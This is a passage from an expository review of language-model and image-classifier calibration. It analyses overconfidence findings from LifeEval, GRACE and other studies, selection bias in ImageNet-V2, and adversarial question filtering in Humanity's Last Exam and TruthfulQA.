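| GPT-4o | chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | .604 | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | .782 | 100% | 0.7% |
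| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | .874 | 99.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | .941 | 100% | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | .996 | 100% | 0% |

The average slope is .168 for the reasoning models and .732 for the chat models. In absolute value, the chat models' average nearly matches the −.72 that Juslin and colleagues found for people on selected general-knowledge questions, and the reasoning models' average is close to the −.20 that remained after both statistical corrections. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which counts as a chat model, has a slope like that of o3, a reasoning model.

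### Why known probabilities help

LifeEval avoids the problem of linear dependency because luck doesn't affect the score. Suppose a judge who knows the life tables gives 10% confidence to a guess that has a 10% chance of being right. Checking the guess against one real death would make her appear 10 points overconfident if it was wrong, or 90 points underconfident if it was right. LifeEval instead compares her confidence with the 10% chance from the tables, so her overconfidence is zero. Merkle's point that even a perfect judge shows a hard-easy effect therefore doesn't apply, and a slope above zero means that the reported confidences are wrong.

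Selecting questions cannot produce overconfidence here either. A judge who knew the probabilities would be calibrated on every question, whatever ages and margins the tester chose. PMM theory can still explain the errors if the models learned the wrong probabilities, but their guesses were good. The best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8% accuracy, while reasoning models averaged 54.2% and chat models 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 guessed almost as well as GPT-4o, but its confidence was 20 points higher. It must be misjudging how much ages at death vary, or making a mistake when it turns that knowledge into a confidence figure.

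### Random error or insensitivity?

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise in confidence as a signal of accuracy, but they also describe the models as not sensitive enough to difficulty. These are different explanations, and LifeEval gives some grounds for choosing between them.

Random errors in individual reports should largely cancel when averaged over the nearly 190 questions at each margin. They can shift the average only near the ends of the scale. Suppose a judge's private confidence were always correct, but her reports contained normally distributed error with a variance of .02, the value Juslin and colleagues estimated for people. If her private confidence were 9.6%, she would report about 12% on average, and if it were 92.0%, about 89.5%. The models' averages of 34.2% and 80.5% are much further from the truth, so most of their error must be systematic.

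The crossover point also suggests a bias in the chat models. LifeEval's confidence scale runs from 0% to 100%, so random error alone should put the change from overconfidence to underconfidence near 50%. The published slopes and averages imply a crossover at about 53% for reasoning models and 75% for chat models. A chat model would show this pattern if it started from its confidence on ordinary questions and adjusted too little for the margin. Training may also have raised its confidence in general. Michael and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings could lead a model to sound more certain if raters prefer assured answers.

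The study cannot show how much random error the models' stated confidence contains, because each model answered each question once and all but o3 ran at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model picks the most probable token. Asking the same question many times at a higher temperature would reveal how much a model's stated confidence varies. Averaging those answers would not close the 25-point gap at the 1-year margin, but their spread would show how much the ends of the confidence scale contribute to that gap for each model.

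Another sign of systematic bias comes from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which reports models' confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. When each option was presented as the model's own answer, they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When each was presented as a user's proposal, the total was between 135% and 243%. Random error as large as people's would raise the total to about 111% at most. Item selection cannot explain the excess, since the probabilities must add up to 100% on misleading questions too.

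### Rounding and knowledge of the life tables

Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their LifeEval reports, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. If models used all whole percentages equally often, the share would be about 20%. Michael and colleagues point out that people round in the same way. But rounding to the nearest 5% moves a report by at most 2.5 points, so it cannot explain an average error of 25 points. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded nine times out of ten and still had one of the lower slopes.

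A more serious concern is that the life tables containing the answers are public and were probably in the models' training data. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the reasoning behind 8,261 answers for knowledge of specific table values. It found strong evidence in 22% and weak evidence in another 27%. The four models whose answers most often showed strong evidence all had slopes below .2, so their good calibration may come from memorized table values.

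When Michael and colleagues kept only the answers that showed no sign of memorisation, the average slopes hardly changed: .197 for reasoning models and .728 for chat models. But this left only 35 to 45 answers each for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and o3's slope rose to .412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because 692 of its answers remained. Its slope on those was .177, so a model can follow difficulty closely without showing any sign of having memorised the tables.

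In PMM theory, a model that has learned the tables has correct beliefs about this reference class. Exposure to the tables therefore does little to weaken LifeEval as a test of calibration on familiar material, but it makes the comparison between reasoning and chat models harder to interpret.

### Asking for confidence before the answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. They compared the models' confidence with that of people in Moore and Healy's experiments. The models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did. The comparison is inexact because the models answered different questions, as Moore and Healy's were no longer available.

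Xu and colleagues then separated the confidence from the answer. In their method, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. It answers the questions in a separate prompt. This changes two things at once, since the model gives its confidence earlier and also gives it as a count rather than a probability. A "quiz" prompt, in which the model first answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right, helps to separate the two. The table shows the average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level. (The paper's own column of averages has the figures for Claude and GPT-4o in each other's rows.)

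| Model | Confidence with each answer | Count after answering | Count before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 points | 24.7 points | 14.5 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 points | 38.7 points | 13.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 points | 17.9 points | 13.2 points |

Asking for a count made Claude worse and the other two somewhat better. Asking before the answer helped all three, mostly on hard questions. For GPT-4o on expert chemistry, ECE fell from 48.5 points to 16.1. On easy questions, asking before the answer could worsen calibration. On college biology, where Claude got nearly nine in ten questions right, its ECE rose from 4.2 points to 17.1.

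Xu and colleagues propose that producing an answer makes a model default to a standard level of confidence. For GPT-4o, the new method made confidence follow accuracy more closely. For Llama and Claude, confidence was lower but still varied fairly little with difficulty. Lower confidence reduces ECE on hard questions and can raise it on easy ones, so the improvement in these two models is weak evidence that they became more sensitive to difficulty.

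The models were also more confident when Xu and colleagues told them to answer as an expert than as a layman, but their accuracy was about the same.

### Questions that get easier clue by clue

Another way to control difficulty is to keep the answer fixed and add evidence. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used 243 trivia questions, each with at least five sentences of clues that run from obscure to obvious. In live matches between 17 human teams and three language models, a team could interrupt at any point to answer, but lost points if it was wrong. A model interrupted once its confidence passed a threshold the researchers had set in advance.

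GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often than people did, especially when few clues had appeared. Their weaker knowledge was only part of the reason. In a separate comparison limited to moments when a player or model had the right answer in mind, people were more than 50% likely to interrupt on most questions, and the models less than 45% likely. As more clues appeared, people with the right answer became more willing to interrupt, but the models became less willing. The models seem to have failed to give more weight to more evidence, as the insufficient-adjustment account describes.

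Selection may also have contributed to the overconfidence. The question writers revised each question so that an older model, GPT-3.5, answered wrongly until at least the second-to-last sentence, and they could keep clues that made it confidently wrong. One question about the novelist Alice Walker mentions her trip to write about Zora Neale Hurston, and GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston". In PMM theory's terms, a name in a clue is usually a good guide to the answer, but this one misled the model. GRACE therefore cannot show that difficulty alone caused the overconfidence.

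### Estimating the number of right answers

In the German cities experiments, students were overconfident about single answers but did not overestimate their total scores. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and chatbots for similar estimates of their total scores. In one of their five studies, 110 people answered 22 two-option trivia questions, and four chatbots each took the same test 100 times. Both the people and the chatbots estimated their scores before and after the test.

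| | Right, of 22 | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

People showed the same confidence-frequency effect as the German students. They had to give each answer a confidence of at least 50%, which implies at least 11 right answers out of 22, yet afterwards they estimated that they had fewer than 10 right. ChatGPT and Gemini instead greatly overestimated their number of right answers.

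Xu and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison for GPT-4o. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a factual test, its mean confidence in single answers was 87%, and it was right on 31%. When it estimated how many answers it got right, its estimates came to 78%, and the true figure was 36%. On 100 questions from another set, which it found easier, its mean confidence was 77%, its estimates came to 78%, and it was right 74% of the time in both conditions. The gap between confidence and estimated frequency was therefore 9 points on the first set and about zero on the second. The German students' gap also shrank when they counted over fewer questions, so a small gap over series of ten is not very unusual. More importantly, the students' estimates were close to or below their true scores, while GPT-4o's estimate on SimpleQA was 42 points too high.

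PMM theory may explain this, because it traces such estimates to experience of similar tests. A chatbot may have read about tests, but it does not normally remember its own past scores. In another study by Cash and colleagues, people and chatbots guessed what 20 hand-drawn sketches showed, after a practice round in which they learned the right answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would recognise ten sketches, recognised about one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. People recognised 12.4, and their estimates were more accurate after the test than before.

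Random error between runs cannot explain ChatGPT-4o's overconfidence on the trivia questions. Over 100 runs, it overestimated its score by 3.4 on average, and the standard deviation of its estimates was only 0.7. Averaging the estimates would remove this variation but leave the whole overestimate. The choice of questions could explain it, because the researchers wrote them rather than drawing them at random. Questions that mislead ChatGPT need not mislead people, and on this test the questions that people found hard were not the ones that the chatbots found hard.

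### Signs of difficulty in a model's answers

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* that a model's answers contain information about how hard a question is. They measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by the share of other models that got them wrong. Then they rewrote each problem in seven ways, such as reordering it or translating it into Chinese, and recorded how often a model's answers differed between versions. Their finding counts against one possible explanation for why confidence responds too little to difficulty, which is that the model has no information about difficulty.

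This disagreement among answers correlated with difficulty at about .54, whereas uncertainty in the model's token probabilities correlated at only about .25. The difference remained even among problems the model had solved. For example, Qwen3-8B solved one problem that most other models failed, but across the seven rewordings it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice. Repeated questioning can therefore reveal difficulty through changes in the answers, even when averaging the stated confidences would not help.

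*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam, found that the models could identify the very hardest tasks, but that their ratings of the rest barely matched their own success. Adding irrelevant information to a problem did the most damage when the model had rated it easy.

### Newer models

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that overconfidence was higher on hard tasks than on standard ones for all twelve models tested. The average rose from 20 points to 42, and Claude went from slight underconfidence (−2.5 points) to overconfidence of almost 20 points.

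Harder questions do not always make models more overconfident. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some were unknowable to anyone who had not been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models tended to give their answers to these questions 25% confidence, the right figure for a blind guess, but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. PMM theory predicts this for someone who finds no usable cue and has some luck. The worst-calibrated model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was very overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

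The same study compares the models with one human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The comparison uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The volunteer scored .105, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at .103. Guessing blindly and always reporting 25% confidence would score .1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. One volunteer is too few to show how the models compare with people in general.

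Newer models' stated confidence can still be a poor guide to whether an individual answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models, including Claude Fable 5, could judge a writer's age. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence averaged 68% and correlated at only .12 with whether its answer was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across models, so a confidence figure was a better indicator of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was correct.

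Models may be better calibrated when they can calculate the probability. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on problems with known answers. For example, if 10% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having the condition. In a later experiment with a different set-up, a short worked calculation brought the average error close to its minimum, while asking for several weighted estimates increased it. These estimates came from a single response, so their errors were not independent, and the experiment does not fairly test whether averaging removes random error.

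## ImageNet-V2 and the effect of noisy image selection

In LifeEval, Michael and colleagues could calculate how hard each question was. Nobody can do this for photographs, so researchers who want two equally hard sets of images must estimate how hard each image is. Random error in these estimates can make a new test harder than the old one, as happened with ImageNet-V2.

### Rebuilding the test set

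ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard test covers 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne". By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same test images for almost a decade, so the models might have become good at those particular images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a new test set, built by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible.

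The ImageNet-V2 researchers collected candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, as the original ImageNet team had, and from about the same period. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to look at grids of 48 images and select every one that showed a given object. At least ten workers saw each image. The share who selected it is its acceptance rate, which the paper calls selection frequency. Each grid also included some original test images, so the researchers could calculate acceptance rates for those too.

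For each class, they matched the new images to the original ones by acceptance rate. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had acceptance rates between 60% and 80%, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that range. Finally, they removed wrongly labelled images by hand. The 10,000 new images had an average acceptance rate of 73%, compared with 71% for the original images, so the new set should have been about as easy to classify as the original.

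Every model did worse on ImageNet-V2 than on the old test, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance cannot explain these drops, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is only about 1 point. The results also did not look like overfitting to the old test. If years of tuning had caused overfitting, the newest models should have lost the most, but each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

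Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models, and offered a simple model of how this could affect all of them. Each network has a skill $s$, each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and the network's chance of being right is $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

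$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If the average difficulty of the images increases but its spread stays the same, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ should therefore fall by the same amount for every network. It fell by 0.36 for the best model and 0.31 for AlexNet, so a single increase in difficulty could explain most of both drops.

The researchers also built two other test sets from the same candidates.

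| New images | Average acceptance rate | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original acceptance rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Sampled from those with at least 70% acceptance | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most accepted in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy clearly depends on the acceptance rate. But if we interpolate between the last two rows, new images would need an acceptance rate of about 90% to be as easy for the models as the original images, which had a rate of only 71%. The original images must therefore have been easier than new images with the same acceptance rate. Recht and colleagues suspected that this was due to small differences in how people had annotated the images.

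### Two piles of coins

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a statistical reason for the difference and illustrates it with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and looks for coins in pile B that match those in pile A. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times and so appear to match. But the coin is still fair, so its next ten flips will probably give about five heads. The first ten flips cannot reveal the mistake, because they were used to choose the coin.

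An annotator's decision about an image is like one coin flip. Each image has a true acceptance rate, the share of all possible annotators who would select it, but ten annotators provide only a rough estimate of that rate. The original test images had already passed a filter for high acceptance when ImageNet was built, whereas the Flickr candidates had not. If eight of ten annotators select an image, a Flickr candidate is therefore more likely than an original test image to be a hard image that scored high by chance.

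Engstrom and colleagues calculate the effect for a simple case. Suppose the candidates' true acceptance rates follow a beta distribution, a common family of curves for proportions, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The original images follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$, which has a higher average. If $n$ annotators see each image, the true acceptance rates $s$ in the matched set have the distribution

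$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{original}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{candidates}}(s).$$

The matched set is thus a mixture of the distribution the researchers wanted and the unfiltered one. With $\alpha=\beta=2$, the average true rate is 60% for the original images and 50% for the candidates.

| Annotators per image | Weight of the unfiltered distribution | Average true acceptance rate in the matched set |
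|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 29% | 57.1% |
| 40 | 9% | 59.1% |

In every row, the scores used for matching average 60%, so the new set looks as easy as the original. The bias comes from using those scores to choose images from a pool with a lower average. The annotators' errors are random and don't skew the scores up or down. For an image that eight of ten annotators selected, the expected true selection rate is 73% if it is an original and 71% if it is a candidate.

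### Measuring acceptance again

To check whether this had happened to ImageNet-V2, Engstrom and colleagues collected fresh annotations for all the new images and some of the original ones. Forty workers saw each image, in grids that mixed the two sets with no labels showing which set an image came from. The average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the first measurement the new images had been 2 points ahead.

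Both rates were higher than before, probably because the second team paid more and admitted only workers with good records. This is unlikely to have favoured either set, since the same workers judged both. But to rule out any effect of the new procedure, the team also looked for the bias in the first team's data, and found it in three ways:

- They repeated the matching with only five annotators per image, then checked the chosen images against the annotators they had left out. The average acceptance rate fell from 71% to 69%.
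- Matching with five annotators instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from about 12 points to 14.
- They removed the candidates that few of the left-out annotators had selected, then matched again. The new set had almost the same measured acceptance rate as one from the full pool, but models were about 3 points more accurate on it. With error-free scores, the choice of pool would have made no difference.

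They then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the true acceptance rates had matched. Giving more weight to new images that many of the 40 annotators accepted reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained, because even 40 annotators give a noisy score. To correct for this, they used the jackknife, which recalculates the result with each annotator left out in turn and extrapolates to an unlimited number of annotators. This gave a gap of 4.6 points. Fitting curves to the true acceptance rates gave 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. By this last estimate, differences in acceptance explain about 8 of the 12 lost points.

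The corrected figure depends on the choice of curves, although the result changed little when the team made them more or less flexible. The team also lists two influences it could not measure. Some annotators accept more images of every kind, which adds further noise. Standards may also have changed since ImageNet was first built. The original images have passed both the old and new standards, but the new images have passed only the new one. Either influence could account for part of the remaining 3.6 points.

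This explanation does not apply to every rebuilt test. Recht and colleagues also made a new version of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on it than on the original. Two of the researchers labelled those images themselves instead of using crowd workers' acceptance rates, so the drop must have another cause.

### The same effect in studies of people

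Regression in human calibration studies arises from the same two conditions, selection on a noisy score and a population that differs from the one it is matched to. Both are necessary. The matching would work if the scores had no error. If the candidates and the original images had the same distribution of true acceptance rates, scores that were too high by chance would be equally common in both, and the formula would give the right distribution for any number of annotators.

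Both conditions also hold in Juslin and colleagues' comparison of random and selected question sets, since they matched the sets by measured accuracy and the random sets were easier on average. In both cases, the remedy is to use separate data for selecting and measuring. Klayman and colleagues used a second set of questions, and Engstrom and colleagues used new annotators.

In the human studies, the noisy score is a person's accuracy or confidence, which is part of the overconfidence score, so noise alone can make a calibrated person look miscalibrated. In ImageNet-V2, the noise is in the annotators' scores, and the model's confidence and accuracy play no part in choosing the images. The chosen images really are harder for the models, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the lower accuracy that models fail on new images that are just like the old ones.

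The case also extends the item-selection account to unintended selection. In Gigerenzer and colleagues' example, K deliberately picks an atypical bottle of wine. Recht's team tried to avoid any such selection, but still got a larger share of hard images than in the original test set.

### Two later studies

If the new images are harder, we might expect people to do worse on them too. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this with five trained people, all co-authors of the paper, who labelled 1,000 images from each set in random order. Many images contain several objects, so the researchers counted any valid label as correct. The participants scored between 92% and 97% on the original images, and each person's score on the new images was within 1 point of their original score. Models still lost 5 to 8 points under the same scoring.

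This seems to conflict with the finding that crowd workers accepted the new images less often, but the two groups worked very differently, which may explain the discrepancy. The trained people had a written guide and 100 example photographs of each class, and spent a median of 26 seconds on an image, while the crowd workers scanned grids of 48. Someone who looks carefully may recognise an image that a hurried worker passes over. Three of the five trained people had also annotated the same images in an earlier phase, but the two who had not seen them got similar results.

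Shankar's team corrected for images with several valid labels but not for noisy selection, and Engstrom's team did the reverse, so the loss of 5 to 8 points does not directly challenge the estimate of 3.6 either. Shankar's study shows that images can be harder for models without being harder for trained people, so difficulty for one is a poor guide to difficulty for the other.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 to images with several valid labels (*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*). By their count, 48% of ImageNet-V2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the original images. Across 315 models, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points when only the official label counted as correct, and by 0 to 11 points when any valid label did. With any valid label accepted, 78 of the models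 lost less than 1 point.

However, the extra labels for the two sets came from different annotation projects. If the annotators of the new set were more generous, models would gain more from the extra labels there, and the gap would shrink for that reason alone. Shankar's team annotated both sets and found a much smaller difference. Anzaku and colleagues report the Shankar team's figures as 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the original ones, in samples of 1,000 each. The two explanations may also overlap, since crowd workers may be less likely to select an image in which the named object is one of many. The shares of the drop that the two studies explain therefore should not be added together.

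### Confidence on the new images

Noisy selection explains why accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2, but not how much confidence fell. Researchers still use the set to test calibration under natural distribution shift, for example in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test for older networks, and 2.2 to 3.7 points lower for newer ones, which were underconfident on the original test. If each network's calibration errors were all in the same direction on both sets, confidence fell by about 2 to 5 points less than accuracy. Given the average accuracy loss of 11.7 points, confidence would have fallen by about 7 to 10 points, so most of the accuracy loss would not have led to overconfidence.

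These figures cannot separate the effect of noisy selection from the effects of other differences between the two sets. A more direct test would be to group the images by re-measured acceptance rate and check whether confidence falls as much as accuracy from the easiest group to the hardest.

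## Humanity's Last Exam and other tests built from model failures

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests language models on expert-level academic knowledge. It is hard by design, because its organisers rejected questions that leading models could answer, whereas ImageNet-V2 became harder than the original test by accident. This makes HLE the closest machine counterpart to the selected general-knowledge questions in the German cities experiments. HLE's selection was much stricter, because quiz writers tend to favour surprising questions but don't remove every question that people get right.

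### How the organisers chose the questions

HLE is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. As Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam*, each question was first tested on several models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions with short exact answers went forward only if every model failed them, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

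*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (HLE consortium of organisers and contributors, 2026) reports that the organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models would fail, of which about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and helped contributors improve them, which left about 6,000 candidates. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. The organisers later replaced some questions after public feedback. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, and removed those that were easy to find online (Scale AI, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The final public set has 2,500 questions. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription.

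Contributors could revise a question and try again. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change details such as the number of options. Contributors were like K, the wine taster who picks atypical bottles, except that K could not check in advance which bottles would fool his guest.

### The first results

Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The organisers report a root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each confidence bin before averaging:

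$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2}.$$

GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right with an RMS error of 89 points, and o1 got 8.0% right with an error of 83. Most of the models tested had errors above 70.

These RMS errors limit what the overconfidence scores can be, although they don't measure overconfidence directly. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, so the RMS error is never smaller than ECE. No gap can exceed 100 points, so ECE is never smaller than the square of the RMS error, with both written as proportions. For o1, ECE must therefore lie between 69 points ($0.83^2$) and 83. Because o1 gets so few questions right, nearly all of this calibration error has to be overconfidence.

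The HLE consortium argues that models with such low accuracy should recognise their uncertainty instead of giving wrong answers confidently. PMM theory suggests that even a well-calibrated model might give wrong answers confidently, because it cannot detect that someone has removed the questions it would have got right.

### What selection does to calibrated models

Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, each with 80% confidence, and gets 800 right. If a tester keeps only the 200 it got wrong, the model's accuracy on the new test is 0% and its confidence is still 80%. Its overconfidence score is 80 points, even though it was calibrated on the original 1,000 questions.

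Suppose a second model, also calibrated, takes the 200-question test. It is 80% confident on every question and gets 200 of the original 1,000 wrong. Its score on the test depends on how many of those 200 questions the first model also got wrong.

| Second model's errors | Right, of the 200 questions kept | Confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first model's | 160 | 80% | 0 |
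| Half shared with the first model | 100 | 80% | +30 points |
| All shared with the first model | 0 | 80% | +80 points |

For a calibrated model B that is equally confident on every question, the score on a test made from model A's errors is

$$P(\text{B wrong} \mid \text{A wrong}) - P(\text{B wrong}).$$

A test built from one model's failures is a fair test of another model only if the two models' errors are unrelated. If they tend to make the same mistakes, questions chosen because the first model got them wrong will also be unusually hard for the second, even if the tester never used it.

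Nearly one attempt in five passed the HLE filter, which implies that the models share many failures. If four models each failed 20% of questions independently, all four would fail on only one question in 625.

Models can share errors for two reasons, however, and the first makes a calibrated model look more overconfident than the second. Some questions mislead every model because they have all learned the same misleading clue from similar training text. Other questions require knowledge that no model has, and a calibrated model that can recognise them will give them low confidence. Suppose the first model had instead given 95% confidence to 800 of the 1,000 questions and 20% to the other 200. It would still make 200 errors (40 and 160), but its mean confidence on them would be 35%, so the same filter would produce 35 points of overconfidence instead of 80. Selection therefore exaggerates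 overconfidence most in models that can't tell hard questions from easy ones.

### Models inside and outside the filter

If the filter caused the overconfidence directly, the models used in it should look much more overconfident than those that were not. The table combines results from the HLE consortium with Scale AI's figures of 18 February 2026, as reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column gives the approximate error of a model with the same accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence.

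| Model | In the filter? | Accuracy | RMS error | RMS error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% | 88 | 95 |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Nova Pro | no | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | no | 4.5% | 77 | 95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no | 7.8% | 75 | 92 |
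| GLM 4.5 | no | 8.3% | 79 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5% | 73 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | no | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | no | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| GPT-5 Pro | no | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | no | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |

The four filter models have an average error of 86 points, compared with 78 for the six other models with less than 10% accuracy. Being in the filter therefore seems to add about 8 points at most, and some of that may come from other differences between older and newer models.

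This does not rule out the filter as a cause, because the outside models were almost as inaccurate as the filter models. If Nova Pro's errors were unrelated to GPT-4o's, it would have done about as well on these questions as on all the submissions. Instead, it got 4.4% right. Either the same clues misled it or the questions were too hard for it too, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

Luck played little part in the filter models' failures. If they had failed mainly because of random variation between answers, their accuracy would have recovered when they were tested on the same questions again, but they got only 3% to 8% right. The consortium attributes this small recovery to inconsistent guessing and to the looser rule for multiple-choice questions.

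Models of 2026 are far more accurate than earlier ones, but not always much better at recognising their errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is 39 points lower than GPT-4o's. Most of that improvement must come from having more right answers, since a model with Gemini's accuracy that claimed certainty about every answer would have an error of about 54, only 4 points more than Gemini's own. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro have errors about 20 to 25 points lower than they would if they always claimed certainty, so they seem to express less confidence on some of the questions they get wrong.

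Accuracy has continued to rise. On a version called HLE (Diamond), Scale Labs lists a top score of 60.6%, with Gemini 4 Argon third at 53.2%. As models stop sharing the errors of the 2024 filter models, HLE becomes more like an ordinary hard exam for them. However, the consortium notes that developers of newer models have had access to the public questions. A model that has learned that questions in this style are usually too hard for models could treat HLE as its own reference class, in PMM theory's terms, and lower its confidence there without becoming better calibrated elsewhere.

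### Wrong answer keys

A filter based on model failures also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 20 have a wrong official answer, and the models all fail the same 20% of the rest. The filter keeps 196 sound questions and all 20 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 9%.

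HLE seems to contain a fair number of wrong official answers. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the questions. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and HLE's own team partly replicated this, according to the encyclopedia article.

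A model's confidence may be justified when the answer key is wrong. But even if every disputed answer in the key were wrong, and a model had answered all of those questions correctly with complete certainty, this would account for only about 15 points of its overconfidence score, and the early models' scores were several times that.

### TruthfulQA and ImageNet-A

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built an earlier test, *TruthfulQA*, from questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tried draft questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 filtered questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

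Comparing the two groups could show how the filter itself affects GPT-3's results. But the comparison would understate the total effect of selection, because people wrote the unfiltered questions just after spending time finding out what GPT-3 gets wrong.

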